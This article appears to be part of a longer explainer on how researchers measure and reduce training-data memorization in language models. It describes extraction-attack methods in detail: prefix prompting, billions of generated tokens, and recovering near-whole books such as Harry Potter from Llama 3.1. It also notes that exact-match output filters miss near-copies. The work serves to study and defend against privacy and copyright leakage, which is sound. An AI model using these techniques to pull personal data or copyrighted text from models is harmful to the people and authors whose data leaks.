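The Register reported in 2021, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was building a filter to keep personal information out of GPT-3's output. The work had been under way for more than a year, so it began before the paper appeared in December 2020. OpenAI declined to comment.

The filter was meant to replace anything that looked like a real phone number with an obvious fake, such as 111-111-1111. Addresses were harder to filter because they have no fixed format. Such a filter changes what users see but leaves the memorized text in the model. OpenAI later developed a separate tool, Privacy Filter, which it describes as a way to detect and mask personal information in the training data itself (OpenAI, 2025).

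The Register's article also lists social security numbers among the personal information the researchers extracted from GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues do not report finding any in their paper, and mention them only as an example of what an extraction attack could reveal.

*AI chatbots like Google Gemini are exposing people's real phone numbers*, by Guo, reported that chatbots were still giving out real phone numbers in 2026. These cases do not necessarily involve memorization. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the journalist Novak described asking ChatGPT for his own number. It gave him an old one, apparently from a PDF online, which suggests a live web search.

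## How researchers have measured and reduced memorization since

The 604 confirmed samples did not show how much of its training data GPT-2 had memorized. Carlini's team had used prompts of at most ten tokens, checked the output by hand, and counted each sample as either memorized or not. Later researchers changed all three methods, and several of the original twelve authors did much of the early work.

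### Prompts from the training data

What a model reproduces depends heavily on the prompt, so a much more thorough test is to give it the exact text that came before a passage in its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They could take prompts directly from GPT-Neo's training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, because it is public. Four of the six authors, including Tramèr, had worked on the GPT-2 paper.

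The researchers chose about 500,000 passages of different lengths from the Pile, each appearing up to about 900 times in the data, because a random sample would contain hardly any heavily repeated text. They cut each passage 50 tokens before its end, gave the model the first part, and always took the most probable next token. If the model wrote the last 50 tokens exactly, they counted the passage as extractable.

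In this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 made about as much difference as going from 100 to 200. Prompt length had a similar effect. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. The sample is full of repeated text, so these percentages are far higher than the share for the whole Pile. The researchers estimated from random samples that the model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

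Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could explain the trend with size. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text. It completed only about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. Most of what it completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. These results are much stronger evidence on model size than the Reddit-link experiment, which covered fewer than 30 links.

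The 2022 results also bear on the word "eidetic", because the researchers concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text that occurs only once in the data. The rare passages that the largest model completed tended to be easy to predict.

### Automatic checking

An attacker would not normally have the training data to take prompts from, so in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Milad Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and seven others went back to short prompts but automated the checking. They gave nine open models five-token prompts from Wikipedia, had each model generate a billion tokens, and used a program to search that model's training data for matches.

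A match had to be at least 50 tokens long. The researchers had compared newly written news articles with older web text and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, so they doubled that length to be safe. Matches made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens that the models generated.

OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so the researchers searched nine terabytes of other web text for matches to the model's output. About 0.135% of the output matched, and the matches contained 165,628 different 50-token strings. These strings overlap, so their number can't be compared directly with the 2021 paper's 604 memorized samples. A 256-token sample copied in full contains 207 such strings, so 604 samples of that length could contain about 125,000. The two results are therefore closer than they look. The new figure is also a lower bound, because the nine terabytes probably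 lack some of GPT-2's training data and the researchers estimated that generating more output would bring the total to at least 692,000 strings.

Nasr and his co-authors also tested how much an attacker loses by not having the training data. After GPT-Neo's largest model had generated several hundred billion tokens, the short prompts had recovered 35% of the passages it could complete when given their true beginnings, plus 618 passages it could not complete that way. They concluded that earlier attacks had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify.

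### From yes or no to a probability

A model that picks its tokens partly at random may reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. In probabilistic extraction, researchers calculate the chance $p$ of an exact copy, usually 50 tokens long, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without generating any text. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of only 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87% per token.

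A yes-or-no test can miss such passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. One of Meta's Llama models had a 14.3% chance (about one in seven) of continuing a passage word for word, and a 14.8% chance of producing a slightly different version. Greedy sampling produced the slightly different version, so a test for exact copies would have recorded a failure.

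In the same example, the chance rises to at least 72% if near-copies that differ by up to five tokens also count. Adding up the probabilities of all such versions is infeasible, because there are over a trillion even with only two tokens replaced. The researchers instead used a form of beam search to find the most probable ones and added those up, which gives a lower bound. They also tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia. Greedy sampling reproduced 0.61% of them exactly. The figure rose to 1.42% with probabilistic extraction and to 2.57% when near-copies also counted. Katherine Lee is the only one of the nine authors who also worked on the GPT-2 paper.

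### Whole books

An average like 2.57% can hide extreme cases, just as the average training loss can. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers chose half of the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including many popular titles. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, prompting each model with 50 tokens and testing it on the next 50.

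They then measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one extractable passage. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of Books3:

| Model | Harry Potter, $p\geq 1\%$ | Harry Potter, $p\geq 50\%$ | *Sandman Slim*, $p\geq 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
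| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on both books. In most models, the results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim*, so training on a book does not mean that a model has memorized it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

Each coverage test starts from a fresh piece of the real text, so high coverage does not mean that a model will write out a whole book. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, though they had to insert the next chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. They describe this as an extreme case.

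### Telling memorization from good prediction

A capable model can sometimes guess the next few words of a text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, none of whom worked on the GPT-2 paper, argue that researchers should measure how often this happens before they call anything memorized. They measure it with a matched comparison, running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data.

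The researchers first collect $N$ control passages that the model cannot have seen, choosing them in the same way as the training passages. They score every passage, for instance by the probability $p$ above, and then calculate for each training passage $s$:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as }s}{N+1}$$

If $s$ were another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to land at any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so the chance of a $\hat p$ of 0.1% or less would be at most 0.1%. With 5,000 controls, a passage has to beat the fifth-highest control to pass at this level. The test can provide evidence of memorization but not evidence against it.

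Under Carlini's original definition, a model "memorizes" any sentence it can repeat on request. Comparing training passages with control passages from outside the training data solves this problem. Cooper's team asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages of each kind, and it repeated both equally well, so none of them counted as memorized. With this comparison, researchers don't need to ban long prompts or requests for repetition.

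Subtler methods can fail in the same way. One earlier team counted a sentence as memorized if a computer search could find a prompt, shorter than the sentence, that made the model produce it. They used the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with a Llama 2 model, then also found a shorter prompt for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained.

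Measured memorization depends heavily on how many tokens the model has to complete. The researchers gave OLMo 2 50-token prompts from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 newer ones, and checked the next 10 tokens. It completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but the false-positive rate from the newer passages was 1.84%, so good prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single newer passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

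The GPT-2 study made no such comparison and set no minimum length for a match, so the model could have guessed some of the shorter matches without having memorized them. Guessing can't explain the long random strings or the 1,450-line source file that the study recovered.

### Memorized but out of reach

For single books, Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison, matching each book in Llama 3.1's training data with one by the same author published after training. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book and used the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage as the threshold. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was about $10^{-21}$, and passages above it covered 68.5% of the book.

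No one will ever see most of this text in the model's output. The chance that a passage appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p=10^{-21}$, the model would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing the passage. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, the model would reproduce exact passages covering only 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% if near-copies count. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it both passes the matched comparison and will almost certainly be produced within a realistic number of attempts.

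The 68.5% figure is less certain than the Wikipedia results because it depends on one control book, and the researchers cannot calculate a false-positive rate for it. However, when they multiplied the threshold by 100,000, coverage fell only to 55.6%. The method also does not find memorization everywhere, since only one passage passed for *Killer Instinct*, another of the four books.

### Two objections

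Liu and others argued in 2025 that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete a text word for word even when that exact text was never in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data often contains near-duplicates of such text, so the model was in effect trained on it. They add that a matched comparison already accounts for what a model can predict without memorization. This seems right as a defense of extraction as evidence, but Liu's point still matters to someone who wants a passage removed, since deleting the exact copy may achieve little if near-copies remain.

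*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization* (2025) raises a different objection, that researchers overrate leaked training text as a threat to privacy. Some of the extraction research supports this view. Carlini and colleagues accepted in 2022 that an attacker who needs an exact 100-token prompt will probably fail. But *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that researchers have extracted training text, including personal information, from deployed chatbots.

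### How the defenses have fared

The simplest defense is deduplication, since repeated text is much easier to extract. Katherine Lee, Carlini and others trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the same web data: one unchanged, one with near-duplicate documents removed, and one with repeated 50-token strings removed. When Carlini and colleagues later tested these models on passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the third model had memorized 1.2% of them, compared with 3.6% for the first. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because it had missed slightly different versions of the same text.

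Removing only duplicate documents may do very little to reduce memorization. The Pythia models come in ordinary and deduplicated versions, and Nasr's team extracted about 1.28 million different strings from the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model and 1.31 million from the deduplicated one. They attributed the similar results to deduplication that was too coarse.

Differential privacy, in its basic form, guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one record from the training data changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Developers achieve this by limiting each record's influence on the parameters and adding random noise. The guarantee weakens quickly for repeated text. If $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is a factor of 2.7 for text in one record and about 22,000 for text in ten. Carlini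 and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training with differential privacy was expensive and generally produced worse models, and that developers rarely used it. Google has since trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy.

The effect of data curation is less clear. Meta trained another family of models, OPT, on a filtered and deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The filtering could explain this, but so could the differences between the datasets. Nasr's team suggest another reason, that Meta trained OPT for a relatively short time.

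Filters that block exact copies of training text miss near-copies. In a test of Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages that counted as extractable only if near-copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the chance of an exact copy was zero, so a filter that matches only the exact 50 tokens would never catch them. Many of the differences were small, such as the spacing around a dash, and a filter with looser matching could ignore them.

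Audits have improved the most. Developers can now prompt a model with its own training data, check millions of outputs automatically, and compare the results with text the model has not seen. Audits are still harder for outsiders because most companies keep their training data secret. Random prompts also recovered 618 passages from GPT-Neo that other prompts missed, so an audit that finds nothing does not prove a model is safe.

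### Does a model contain a copy?

If a model counts legally as containing a copy of a book, then making or downloading the model could infringe copyright even if it never outputs any of the book. In November 2025, a German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. American courts have not yet decided the question. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that under current law they will probably find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, though the two consider that result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) On that test, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 would reproduce within 100,000 attempts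 matters more than the 68.5% it has memorized, and even 100,000 attempts may be too many to count as straightforward.
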